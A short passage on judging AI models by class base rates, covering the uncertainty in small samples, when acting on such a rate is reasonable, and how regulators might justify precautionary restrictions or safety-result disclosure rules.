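If a model within the limit would save the company $60,000, rejecting the model without a trial makes sense only when its chance of exceeding the limit is above 37.5%. Six out of 20 is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 15% to 52%, which falls on both sides of that threshold, so the class rate isn't enough to decide whether to reject the model. The company would need more models, a narrower class or a test of the model itself.

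Acting on a class rate is most reasonable when the action takes few resources or can be reversed, when better evidence would arrive too late, and when the decision would be the same across the plausible range of rates. Anyone who acts on a class rate should add a line to the form with the decision, the rate at which it would change, and the date or result that would trigger a review.

Regulators can apply the same test. SemiAnalysis's 3.6% figure is relevant to a proposal to make developers publish safety results, because it measures publication directly and covers the releases of nine major companies. Such a rule would also produce the missing evidence. But the same figure can't justify banning Chinese models as unsafe, since a model without a published result may have any rate of risky behaviour.

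If a catastrophe is possible, a regulator may have to impose a burdensome restriction before anyone can measure the rate well. It can defend the restriction by arguing that the harm would be irreversible and that waiting is riskier than acting, without claiming that every model in the class is dangerous. It can also exempt models that pass a specified test.
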